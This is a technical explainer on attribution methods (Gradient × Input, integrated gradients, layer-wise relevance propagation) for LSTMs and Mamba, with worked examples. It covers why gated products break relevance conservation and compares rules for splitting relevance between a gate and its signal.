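# Relevance propagation and gradient attribution through LSTMs and selective state-space models

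## What attribution scores are, and how LSTMs and Mamba compute

An attribution method takes one output of a neural network and gives each part of the input a signed score for how much it contributed to that output. In a language model, the parts are tokens, which are words or word fragments. A positive score means the token raised the output, and a negative score means the token lowered it. Much of the literature calls this score "relevance". Researchers use the scores to find out what a prediction depends on, especially when a model may be right for the wrong reason.

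Recurrent networks read a sequence token by token into a memory of fixed size. The best-known design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dates from 1997. Mamba, from 2023, belongs to a newer family called selective state-space models. Both control their memory by multiplying one function of the input by another, and the usual attribution methods give scores that no longer add up to the output when applied to such a product.

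In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) trained a small Mamba model on SST-2, a collection of English film review sentences labelled positive or negative. They compared six attribution methods on a sentence complaining that "at least one scene is so disgusting" that viewers may not keep their lunch down. All six gave "disgusting" a positive score for the negative label, but they agreed much less on the other words. The method that the paper proposes concentrated on "so" and "disgusting", while the gradient-based methods scattered their scores noisily over the sentence. The appeal of the tidier scores is not evidence that they are correct, since a classifier may well rely on words that a person would ignore.

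In the same paper, a Mamba model had to find a passkey, 6300, in a long run of filler sentences, and it produced the right digits. But the attribution scores pointed to a different sentence, one about passing a key to room 6300, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

### Scores from gradients

Write $f_c(x)$ for the output under study, usually the logit of class $c$, which is the raw class score before the model turns scores into probabilities. Token $t$ enters the network as an embedding, a vector $x_t$ of $D$ numbers $x_{t,d}$. Attribution methods first score each of these numbers. The token's own score is then the sum over its embedding dimensions:

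$$R_t = \sum_{d=1}^{D} R_{t,d}$$

The simplest choice uses the derivative alone. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, define the *Gradient* score as

$$R_{t,d} = \left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{t,d}}\right)^2$$

so that a token's score is the squared length of its gradient vector. This measures how sensitive the output is to the token. It is never negative, and so it cannot mark a word that speaks against the prediction.

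*Gradient × Input* multiplies the derivative by the value itself:

$$R_{t,d} = x_{t,d}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

Summing over dimensions gives the dot product of embedding and gradient. A token with embedding $(0.5, -1)$ and gradient $(2, 0.3)$ gets a score of $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. For a linear model without a constant term, the scores are exact because each is a coefficient times a feature value, and they sum to the output.

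A score that multiplies by the slope can miss an input's effect where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the score is zero too, even though $x$ caused the whole increase.

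Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. In general, the scores sum to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

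The method needs a baseline and many gradient computations. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding as the baseline. They acknowledge that no word has this embedding, but argue that training leaves unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero can represent a lack of importance. In practice, a sum over discrete steps replaces the integral. They found that 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral to within 5% on most networks, but used 100 to 1,000 on an LSTM translation system because it was so nonlinear. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, and adding steps if the two don't match. SmoothGrad, a related method, averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added, so it also needs many gradient computations.

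### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sets the relevance of the output unit to the output value $f_c(x)$ and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, using a fixed rule for each kind of layer. It needs only one forward and one backward pass.

For a linear layer $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, with inputs $z_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and bias $b_j$, the common choice is the epsilon rule:

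$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum. The stabilizer $\epsilon$, a small positive number, keeps the denominator away from zero when the contributions nearly cancel.

Suppose an output unit has inputs $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1$, weights 3 and −2, and no bias. The contributions are 6 and −2, so $z_j = 4$. If the unit has relevance $R_j = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0$, input 1 receives $6/4 \times 2 = 3$ and input 2 receives $-2/4 \times 2 = -1$. Input 1 receives more than the total relevance because input 2's contribution is negative, but the two scores still sum to 2.

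That equality is called *conservation*. The relevance entering a layer in the backward pass equals the relevance leaving it, or $\mathcal{R}(x) = \mathcal{R}(y)$ for a layer with input $x$ and output $y$. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), a book chapter on LRP for recurrent networks, compares conservation to Kirchhoff's law for electric current. If it holds at every layer, the token scores sum to $f_c(x)$, and each can be read as a share of the output. Conservation alone does not make the scores informative, because a rule that assigned the entire output to the first token would also satisfy it.

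If we add a bias of 1 to the example, the unit's value becomes 5, and the inputs receive $6/5 \times 2 = 2.4$ and $-2/5 \times 2 = -0.8$, a total of 1.6. The missing 0.4 goes to the bias, which the chapter treats as another input unit with the constant value 1. That unit has no inputs of its own, so the relevance stops there. We can't attribute it to any token, since the bias is the same for every text. The gap between the relevance on a layer's inputs and on its outputs is the *conservation residual*. A stabilizer also causes a residual. With no bias and an exaggerated $\epsilon = 1$, the denominator is again 5 and 0.4 is again lost. Arras and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.001$ for sentiment models and zero for toy tasks, so the stabilizer loses little or no relevance there.

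At an activation function that acts on each unit separately, such as ReLU or tanh, LRP passes the relevance through unchanged. This is what separates it from Gradient × Input, and the two coincide under conditions that Arras and colleagues state: $\epsilon = 0$, and no nonlinearities except ReLU and max pooling (which keeps the largest of several values). The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose that every unit $j$ in some layer holds $R_j = z_j\,\partial f_c/\partial z_j$. The output unit does, because its derivative with respect to itself is 1. With $\epsilon = 0$ the rule for the layer below becomes

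$$R_i = z_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z_j} = z_i\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z_i}$$

by the chain rule, which is Gradient × Input one layer further down. ReLU leaves the pattern intact, since it returns either its input, with slope 1, or zero, with slope 0.

LRP and Gradient × Input no longer match for tanh, the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. At an input of 2, tanh outputs 0.964 and its slope is only 0.071. LRP passes on all the relevance, whereas Gradient × Input keeps $2 \times 0.071 / 0.964$, or about 15% of it. LSTMs use tanh throughout and also contain products, so Arras and colleagues object to the claim in earlier literature that the two methods are the same. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues still use the equivalence for Mamba, computing their LRP scores as Gradient × Input after changing the backward pass to treat certain factors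 as constants.

Sundararajan and colleagues object more fundamentally that LRP can assign different scores to two networks that give identical outputs for every input but are wired differently, and they give an example. Integrated gradients give both networks the same scores, because gradients depend only on the function. The objection is mathematically correct, but how much it matters depends on whether one wants to explain the function or a particular network's computation of it. The freedom to choose a rule for each layer also makes it possible to repair how LRP handles products, but that choice needs a justification beyond conservation.

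### The LSTM

At each step an LSTM takes the current embedding $x_t$ and its own previous output $h_{t-1}$ and computes, in the form that Arras and colleagues use,

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
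h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the biases $b$ are fixed after training. Both $h_0$ and $c_0$ are zero. After the last token, a linear layer turns $h_T$ into one score per class.

The vector $c_t$ is the memory, and $g_t$ is the candidate update from the current token. The input gate $i_t$ scales the candidate before it is added to the memory. The forget gate $f_t$ scales the existing memory at every step, so at a constant 0.9, about 35% of an entry remains after ten steps. The output gate $o_t$ scales what is passed to the rest of the network.

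The epsilon rule covers the linear maps inside the brackets, because each multiplies an input-dependent vector by a constant matrix. But in the three products marked $\odot$, $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, $i_t \odot g_t$ and $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, both factors depend on the input. In each product, the factor that scales is called the *gate* and the factor it scales is called the *signal*.

### The Mamba block

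Mamba grew out of state-space models, which update a state $h_t$ at each step by a linear recurrence. Earlier models used the same coefficients at every step, so they could not store one token in the state and leave out the next. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made the coefficients depend on the input, which it calls selection. A Mamba language model is a stack of identical blocks, with normalization layers between them and residual connections that add each block's input to its output.

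1. A short convolution mixes each position with a few before it, and the activation function SiLU, defined as $\mathrm{SiLU}(a) = a \cdot \sigma(a)$, follows: $u_t = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{Conv}(x)_t)$.
2. A second branch computes an output gate from the same block input: $m_t = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{Linear}(x_t))$.
3. Linear maps of $u_t$ give a vector $\tilde B_t$, a vector $C_t$ and a step size $\Delta_t$. The step size also passes through softplus, $\log(1 + e^a)$, which makes it positive.
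4. The block combines the step size with a learned diagonal matrix $A$ to obtain the coefficients of the recurrence:

$$A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad B_t = (\Delta_t A)^{-1}\big(\exp(\Delta_t A) - I\big)\,\Delta_t \tilde B_t$$

5. The selective scan runs over the sequence, separately for each coordinate of $u_t$, starting from $h_0 = 0$:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

6. The output gate scales the result, and a last linear layer follows: $\mathrm{Linear}(y_t \odot m_t)$.

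The coefficients $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ are the *selection parameters*. The matrix $A$ is the same for every input, but $A_t$ depends on the input through $\Delta_t$. A large $\Delta_t$ erases the state and writes in the current token, and a small one keeps the state and adds almost nothing from the token.

This is gating under another name, and Gu and Dao prove it for a special case. Let the state be a single number, with $A = -1$ and $\tilde B = 1$, and let $\Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(a_t)$ with $a_t$ linear in the input. Then $A_t = e^{-\Delta_t} = 1/(1 + e^{a_t}) = 1 - \sigma(a_t)$, and $B_t$ works out as $1 - e^{-\Delta_t} = \sigma(a_t)$. The recurrence becomes

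$$h_t = (1 - \sigma(a_t))\,h_{t-1} + \sigma(a_t)\,u_t$$

which is the LSTM's memory update with a forget gate and an input gate that always sum to one.

An LSTM's gates read $h_{t-1}$, so an early token can affect every later gate in the layer. Mamba's selection parameters depend only on $u_t$, and the scan is linear in its inputs once those parameters are fixed, which helps attribution.

The table lists every product of two input-dependent quantities in the two designs.

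| Model | Where | Signal | Factor that scales it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | memory kept | $c_{t-1}$ | forget gate $f_t$ |
| LSTM | memory written | $g_t$ | input gate $i_t$ |
| LSTM | output | $\tanh(c_t)$ | output gate $o_t$ |
| Mamba | SiLU, in both branches | $a$ | $\sigma(a)$ |
| Mamba | computing $B_t$ | $\tilde B_t$ | a function of $\Delta_t$ |
| Mamba | state kept | $h_{t-1}$ | $A_t$ |
| Mamba | state written | $u_t$ | $B_t$ |
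| Mamba | state read | $h_t$ | $C_t$ |
| Mamba | output gate | $y_t$ | $m_t$ |

Normalization is similar to the listed operations, because it divides a vector by a size computed from that same vector. The labels in the last two columns are less certain for Mamba than for the LSTM. A sigmoid gate lies between 0 and 1, so it can only control how much of a signal passes through, whereas $B_t$, $C_t$ and $m_t$ can exceed 1 or be negative. In $y_t \odot m_t$, it is far from obvious which factor carries the content.

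The model relies on these products. Gu and Dao tested variants on a copying task with irrelevant tokens scattered between the ones to remember. A plain state-space model with constant coefficients reached 18.3% accuracy. Placing the same layer in a Mamba block, with the output gate but no selection, raised accuracy to 56.4%, and the full Mamba block reached 99.8%. An attribution method that mishandles the selective scan therefore mishandles the computation that contributes most to accuracy on this task.

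According to Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, Transformers still dominate language tasks, though state-space models run more efficiently in some long-context settings. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (January 2026), Chen, Thai and colleagues write that purely recurrent models generally trail attention on tasks that demand recall. They add that hybrids, which interleave recurrent and attention layers, match standard Transformers at sizes up to hundreds of billions of parameters, but that few hybrids with frontier-level performance are public.

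The newer recurrent layers have products in the same places. Chen and colleagues give a general form that covers Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, two successors to the 2023 design:

$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t$$

The model reads this state out by multiplying it with a query vector $q_t$. All of $F_t$, $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ depend on the current input.

### The deletion test

Nobody knows how much each word in a film review truly contributes to a model's output, so researchers test attribution scores indirectly. *Faithfulness* is how well the scores reflect what the model used. A deletion test checks this by removing tokens in order of their scores and recording how the output changes.

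It runs in two orders. With the most relevant token first (MoRF), good scores make the output collapse early. With the least relevant first (LeRF), the output should hold up until the end. Plotting the output against the fraction of the input removed gives a curve for each order, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take the difference between the areas under the two:

$$\Delta A^F = A^F_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - A^F_{\mathrm{MoRF}}$$

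The $F$ stands for "flipping", which is what Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call the removal, and higher values are better. They track the logit of the predicted class. Suppose it starts at 4 and falls to 0 once all tokens are removed. If it is 1 after half the tokens are removed in MoRF order and 3.5 in LeRF order, straight lines between the points give areas of 1.5 and 2.75, so $\Delta A^F$ is 1.25. Random scores should give a value near zero, and they did in their experiments. They describe the procedure for images, where they replace pixels with zeros at eleven evenly spaced levels from none to all. For text, tokens take the place of pixels.

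Arras and colleagues ran a simpler version on LSTMs. They deleted one, two or three words from each sentence, joined the remaining words and measured the change in accuracy. Setting the embeddings of the selected words to zero instead of deleting them gave similar results.

*Occlusion* is an attribution method that removes one token at a time and records the drop in the output. It needs an extra forward pass for every token, and it shares a weakness with the deletion test. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that an input with parts removed is unlike the training data, so the output may fall because the input is unusual and not because the removed part mattered. Arras and colleagues tested occlusion on small LSTMs that had learned to subtract one marked number in a sequence from another, and it put only about a quarter of its total score on those two numbers. They suspect that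 the networks went wrong when a marked number was missing, because the training sequences always had two. Using both removal orders in the deletion test reduces the problem, since the unusual inputs affect both curves, but does not eliminate it.

$\Delta A^F$ is also in units of the logit, and logits differ in scale between models and datasets. Values of 1.2 on one model and 7 on another therefore don't show which model's attributions are more faithful. $\Delta A^F$ can rank only methods tested on the same model and data.

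## Why multiplying by a gate breaks conservation, and the rules that restore it

Gradient × Input counts a product twice. Take $y = z_A z_B$, where both factors are linear in the input and have no constant terms, so that $z_A = a \cdot x$ and $z_B = b \cdot x$. By the product rule of calculus,

$$x \cdot \nabla y = (a \cdot x)\,z_B + z_A\,(b \cdot x) = 2\,z_A z_B = 2y$$

For example, let $x = (1, 2)$, $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = (2, -0.5)$. Then $z_A = 3$, $z_B = 1$ and $y = 3$. The gradient is $(7, -0.5)$, so the scores are 7 and −1, which sum to 6.

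The derivative with respect to one factor holds the other fixed, so each factor receives credit for the whole product. Occlusion has the same defect when the two factors come from different tokens, because removing either token eliminates the product. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues derive the "spurious doubling" for Mamba's output gate, where the conservation residual is as large as the relevance.

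Switching from gradients to LRP does not by itself restore conservation. If we apply the epsilon rule to $y = z_A z_B$ and treat $z_B$ as the weight, $z_A$ receives the fraction $z_A z_B / y = 1$ of the relevance $R$. With the roles swapped, $z_B$ also receives all of $R$, so the layer below ends up with $2R$. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove that the epsilon rule violates conservation in this way in Transformers, where attention layers multiply a matrix of attention weights by a matrix of values and both depend on the input. The error has also affected published comparisons. Arras and colleagues consider the recurrent-network results of a 2018 comparison by Ancona and colleagues inconclusive because it sent ordinary gradients through the products.

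An LSTM's gate is a sigmoid of a linear function, so the error there is not a clean factor of two. Let $y = \sigma(a)\,s$, where the signal $s$ and the gate's input $a$ are both linear in $x$ without bias. Since $\sigma' = \sigma(1 - \sigma)$,

$$x \cdot \nabla y = y\,\big(1 + a\,(1 - \sigma(a))\big)$$

At $a = 2$ the gate is 0.88 and the scores sum to $1.24y$. At $a = -2$ the gate is 0.12 and the scores sum to $-0.76y$, which has the wrong sign. The sign is wrong for any gate value below about 0.22. A bias in the gate changes these numbers, because only the input-dependent part of $a$ then multiplies the bracket, but it does not remove the problem.

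### Euler's theorem and the ranking of tokens

A function is homogeneous of degree $n$ if scaling the input by any positive number $c$ scales the output by $c^n$, that is, $f(cx) = c^n f(x)$. A linear map without bias has degree 1, and the product of two such maps has degree 2. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ gives $x \cdot \nabla f(cx) = n\,c^{n-1} f(x)$, and setting $c = 1$ gives Euler's theorem:

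$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = n\,f(x)$$

The left side is the sum of the Gradient × Input scores, so the scores conserve the output only when the degree is 1.

Degrees multiply when layers stack. If each layer multiplies two linear maps of the layer below, with no residual connections, the output has degree 2 after one layer and 4 after two. After $L$ layers the scores sum to $2^L$ times the output, which is 1,024 times the output for ten layers. Dividing a vector by its own length has degree 0, so its scores sum to zero, which is why normalization layers need a rule too.

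Even a huge constant factor would do little harm, because dividing every score by $2^L$ would restore the total without changing the order of the tokens. But in real networks, residual connections make the output a sum of terms of different degrees. If $f = f_1 + f_2$, where $f_1$ has degree 1 and $f_2$ has degree 2, the scores sum to $f_1 + 2f_2$. With $f_1 = 5$ and $f_2 = -3$, the output is 2, but the scores sum to −1.

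The ranking can change as well. Let $f = a + b^2$, where two different tokens supply $a = 3$ and $b = 1.6$, so the output is 5.56. Gradient × Input scores $a$ at 3 and $b$ at $2b^2 = 5.12$, which ranks $b$ first. A conserving rule that shares $b^2$ between its two factors without doubling scores $b$ at 2.56, which ranks $a$ first. Removing $a$ lowers the output by 3 and removing $b$ lowers it by 2.56, so a deletion test would give the same ranking as the conserving rule. Rescaling the Gradient × Input scores to sum to 5.56 gives 2.05 for $a$ and 3.51 for $b$, which still incorrectly ranks $b$ first.

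Gradient × Input therefore inflates the scores of tokens that act through many products relative to those that act through few. In a gated recurrent model, the number of products between a token and the output depends on the token's position and on the path, so the inflation is hard to correct afterward and has to be prevented at each product.

### Four rules for a product

The product is $z_j = z_g z_s$, where $z_g$ is the gate, $z_s$ is the signal, and the output has relevance $R_j$. The LSTM literature has four ways of dividing $R_j$ between the gate and the signal. The last two columns of the table show the results of each for a gate of 0.8 and a signal of −0.5, with $R_j = 1$.

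| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Gate (0.8) | Signal (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_j$ | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional | $\dfrac{z_g}{z_g + z_s}R_j$ | $\dfrac{z_s}{z_g + z_s}R_j$ | 2.67 | −1.67 |
| Absolute-value proportional | $\dfrac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert + \lvert z_s\rvert}R_j$ | $\dfrac{\lvert z_s\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert + \lvert z_s\rvert}R_j$ | 0.62 | 0.38 |
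| Half | $0.5\,R_j$ | $0.5\,R_j$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) proposed signal-take-all for an LSTM that classified film reviews. The proportional rule comes from Ding and colleagues (2017), who worked on machine translation, and from Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2018), who worked on reinforcement learning and also proposed the half rule. Arras and colleagues added the absolute-value variant in their 2019 comparison.

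In every row the two shares add up to $R_j$, so all four rules conserve relevance exactly, except for the effect of a small stabilizer that Arras and colleagues add to the denominators of the two proportional rules. Conservation therefore gives no reason to prefer one rule over another, although they differ in how much relevance they give each factor, and the proportional rule differs even in sign.

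The proportional rule is the hardest to defend. Dividing relevance in proportion to the values makes sense for a sum, where each term adds its own value to the total, but the forward pass of a product never computes $z_g + z_s$. The denominator also approaches zero when the signal is close to minus the gate, which can happen because a tanh signal can be negative. With a gate of 0.8 and a signal of −0.79, the rule splits a relevance of 1 into 80 for the gate and −79 for the signal.

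Absolute values remove the blow-up, but the split still depends on how the gate and signal are scaled. A gate of $0.8$ times a signal of $0.5$ gives the same product as a gate of $0.4$ times a signal of $1$, yet the absolute-value rule assigns the gate 62% of the relevance in the first case and 29% in the second. When the gate is wide open and the signal is weak, the gate receives nearly all the relevance.

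Signal-take-all and the half rule are also easy to implement. To *detach* a value is to treat it as a constant in the backward pass, so that no gradient flows through it. Writing $[\cdot]_{\text{cst}}$ for a detached value, signal-take-all replaces the product by $[z_g]_{\text{cst}}\,z_s$, which is linear in the signal. Gradient × Input then assigns everything to $z_s$. For the half rule, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues detach half of the output:

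$$y = 0.5\,(z_A z_B) + 0.5\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{cst}}$$

The value of $y$ is unchanged but its gradient is halved, so each factor receives half the relevance. They prefer this at Mamba's output gate because it better preserves the gradient's direction. Halving shrinks the gradient without changing its direction, whereas detaching one factor removes one of the gradient's two terms.

### The case for signal-take-all

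The original argument, made by Arras and colleagues in 2017, was informal. They observed that the gate already determines how much of the signal is kept in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes $z_j$ small, so the epsilon rule in the layer above gives $z_j$ little relevance to pass on. If a gate drops from 0.8 to 0.4 while the total in the layer above stays about the same, $z_j$, its relevance and the signal's score are all roughly halved. The gate's value therefore affects the scores, but the tokens that set the gate receive no relevance through it.

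*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* adds that the LSTM's designers intended gates to control the flow of information, not to carry it. Their intention is weak evidence about a trained network, since training can put information anywhere that lowers the error.

The chapter's more formal justification uses deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues introduced in 2017. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight line:

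$$R(z) \approx R(\tilde z) + \sum_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{\tilde z}\,(z_i - \tilde z_i)$$

Deep Taylor decomposition treats the relevance of an upper unit as a function $R$ of the units below it and expands $R$ around a *root point* $\tilde z$, where $R(\tilde z) = 0$. The constant term is therefore zero, and each remaining term is the relevance assigned to one lower unit.

For an LSTM product, let $a_g$ and $a_s$ be the values that enter the sigmoid and the tanh. The chapter models the relevance as

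$$R_j = \sigma(a_g)\,\tanh(a_s)\,c_j$$

with $c_j$ constant near the observed point. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so every root has $a_s = 0$. The nearest root keeps the gate where it is and moves only the signal, to $(a_g, 0)$. The gate has not moved, so its term is zero. Since tanh has slope 1 at zero, the signal's term is $\sigma(a_g)\,a_s\,c_j$. All the relevance goes to the signal.

This term equals $R_j$ exactly if the signal uses the identity or ReLU, but not if it uses tanh. At $a_s = 0.5$, the expansion gives 0.5 where the true factor is $\tanh(0.5) = 0.46$, an overshoot of 8%. At $a_s = 2$, it gives 2 where the true factor is 0.96, more than double. For standard LSTMs the derivation is therefore an approximation, and a poor one where the tanh saturates. Signal-take-all keeps the derivation's conclusion that the gate gets nothing, but assigns $R_j$ to the signal directly, which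 hides the mismatch.

The derivation also depends on the gate being a sigmoid. In a product $z_A z_B$ whose factors can both be zero, the nearest root sets the smaller factor to zero. For $z_A = 3$ and $z_B = 0.5$, the expansion at $(3, 0)$ assigns all the relevance to $z_B$, and if the sizes were swapped it would assign it all to $z_A$. Mamba's output gate is not a sigmoid and can be zero or negative, so the nearest-root argument does not justify favoring the scan's output over the gate. The chapter says to expect a different rule when the gate and the signal are both sigmoids, in which case the product has no root.

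### The case for equal halves

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint payoff among players by adding them one at a time, recording what each one adds, and averaging over all orders. Here the players are the two factors, and an absent factor is set to zero. If $z_A$ enters first, the product stays zero until $z_B$ enters and adds all of $y$. In the other order, $z_A$ adds all of $y$. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor $y/2$. With $N$ factors, only the last to enter adds anything, and each is last equally often, so each gets $y/N$.

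Integrated gradients with a zero baseline agree. On the straight line from zero, both factors scale with $\alpha$, and the derivative with respect to $z_A$ is $\alpha z_B$:

$$z_A \int_0^1 \alpha z_B\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\,z_A z_B$$

The same calculation works for any function that is homogeneous of degree $n \geq 1$. Its gradient has degree $n - 1$, so $\nabla f(\alpha x) = \alpha^{n-1}\,\nabla f(x)$, and

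$$x_i \int_0^1 \alpha^{n-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\,x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

So integrated gradients are Gradient × Input divided by $n$, which removes the excess factor in Euler's theorem. When a function has terms of different degrees, the integral divides each contribution by that term's degree. For $a + b^2$ above, it assigns 3 to $a$ and 2.56 to $b$.

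Achtibat and colleagues reach the half rule for Transformers by both routes. They prove that the Shapley value with a zero baseline gives each of $N$ factors $R/N$, and that a Taylor expansion at the actual input does too. In that expansion each factor's first-order term equals the whole product $y$, so the terms sum to $Ny$ and leave an error term of $-(N-1)y$. Sharing the error equally among the factors leaves $y/N$ for each. For an attention output $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$, with attention weights $A$ and values $V$, they first divide the relevance over the sum by the epsilon rule and then halve each part:

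$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji} V_{ip}\,\frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp} + \epsilon}$$

The values receive the other half of the relevance. CP-LRP, an earlier method by Ali and colleagues (2022), treats the attention weights as constants, which is the signal-take-all rule with the attention weight as the gate.

Achtibat and colleagues compared their method with CP-LRP on models from 2023 or earlier. On the language model Llama 2-7B, they measured the area between the two deletion curves. Their method scored 2.50 and CP-LRP 1.72 on film reviews, and the scores for predicting the next word of Wikipedia text were 10.93 and 7.85. Random scores came out near zero. In a question-answering test on Mixtral 8x7B, the highest-scoring token lay in the marked answer in 96% of cases with their method and 50% with CP-LRP. The gap was smaller on Flan-T5-XL, at 94% to 91%.

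This is some support for giving the gate a share of the relevance, but the methods being compared differ in more than the product rule, because AttnLRP also propagates relevance through the softmax that computes the attention weights. The implementations may also differ elsewhere. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of CP-LRP did not propagate relevance through the feed-forward blocks.

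The half rule depends on using zero as the baseline. For a gate of 0.8 and a signal of 0.5, the product is 0.4, and integrated gradients divides it differently depending on the baseline. If both baselines are zero, each factor gets 0.2. But a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so 0.5 is arguably a better baseline for a gate that no token has influenced. With a baseline of 0.5 for the gate and zero for the signal, the gate gets 0.075 and the signal 0.325. If the gate's baseline is its actual value of 0.8, the gate gets nothing and the signal gets 0.4, which is the signal-take-all rule. The two rules differ in what they assume the gate would have been without the tokens under study, and neither derivation establishes which assumption is right.

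When several factors are multiplied, the half rule's scores depend on how the product is grouped. For $y = z_1 z_2 z_3$, the Shapley value and integrated gradients give each factor a third. Applying the half rule twice gives a quarter, a quarter and a half if the network computes $(z_1 z_2)\,z_3$, but a half, a quarter and a quarter if it computes $z_1\,(z_2 z_3)$. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different scores, which is the objection that Sundararajan and colleagues raised against LRP in general. An LSTM multiplies its memory by a forget gate at every step, so repeated halving matters a great deal there.

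Any rule that gives relevance to a sigmoid gate can also become numerically unstable. Achtibat and colleagues warn that if a unit with a value of zero receives nonzero relevance, the next application of the epsilon rule divides by almost zero. When they tried two older treatments of the softmax that have this flaw, the scores ran from $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$, while the scores from their own treatment stayed between −4 and 4. An LSTM can have the same problem, because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so the gate can still receive relevance. Suppose the gate's input is 2.00 − 1.99 = 0.01 and the half rule gives the gate a relevance of 0.5. LRP passes this unchanged through the sigmoid, and the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0$ turns it into scores of 100 and −99.5. A tanh signal is safe because when it is near zero, the product is too, and little relevance arrives. Mamba's output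 gate is safe for the same reason, since SiLU is zero at zero.

### Objections to deep Taylor decomposition and modified backward passes

In 2020 Sixt, Granz and Landgraf showed that some LRP rules produce image explanations that barely depend on the network's later layers: randomizing the last layer's weights leaves the heatmap unchanged. These rules, chiefly the $z^+$ rule, count only positive contributions. Each layer of the backward pass therefore multiplies by a matrix without negative entries, and the product of many such matrices quickly approaches rank 1. At rank 1 the output can change only the overall scale of the scores, which the usual normalization of heatmaps removes.

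In defense of LRP, Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) applied the $z^+$ rule only to the convolutional layers of an image network and a signed rule to the fully connected layers, and found that the heatmaps then changed with the class. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, reply that the heatmaps remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers, and that the remedy relies on such networks mixing distant parts of an image very little.

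A 2022 study by Arras, Osman and Samek found that the $z^+$ rule was good at highlighting the object that a question about an image referred to, and suggested that the collapse might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network to 93.5% accuracy and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmaps hardly changed when computed for a wrong answer instead of the right one, but changed a lot when the question changed. The network takes in the question at an early stage, and that was enough to put the highlight on the right object. The heatmaps could therefore score well on locating the object while hardly depending on the answer they were meant to explain.

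The LSTM and Mamba work mostly avoids this failure because it uses the epsilon rule or its unstabilized form for linear layers. Both rules keep negative contributions, so the proof about matrices without negative entries does not apply. None of the four product rules caused the collapse either.

Sixt and Landgraf's criticism of deep Taylor decomposition applies more directly. They prove that for ReLU networks, if the root points stay constant under small changes in the input, the method reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root. With a root at zero, this is Gradient × Input. If the roots move with the input, their movement adds a term to the scores that can be made arbitrarily large, and the theory can then justify any explanation. They also tested the root points that four standard rules imply, using a small untrained ReLU network and 1,000 random inputs.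 Under each rule, some roots lay in a region where the network's gradient differs from its gradient at the input, which a first-order expansion does not allow.

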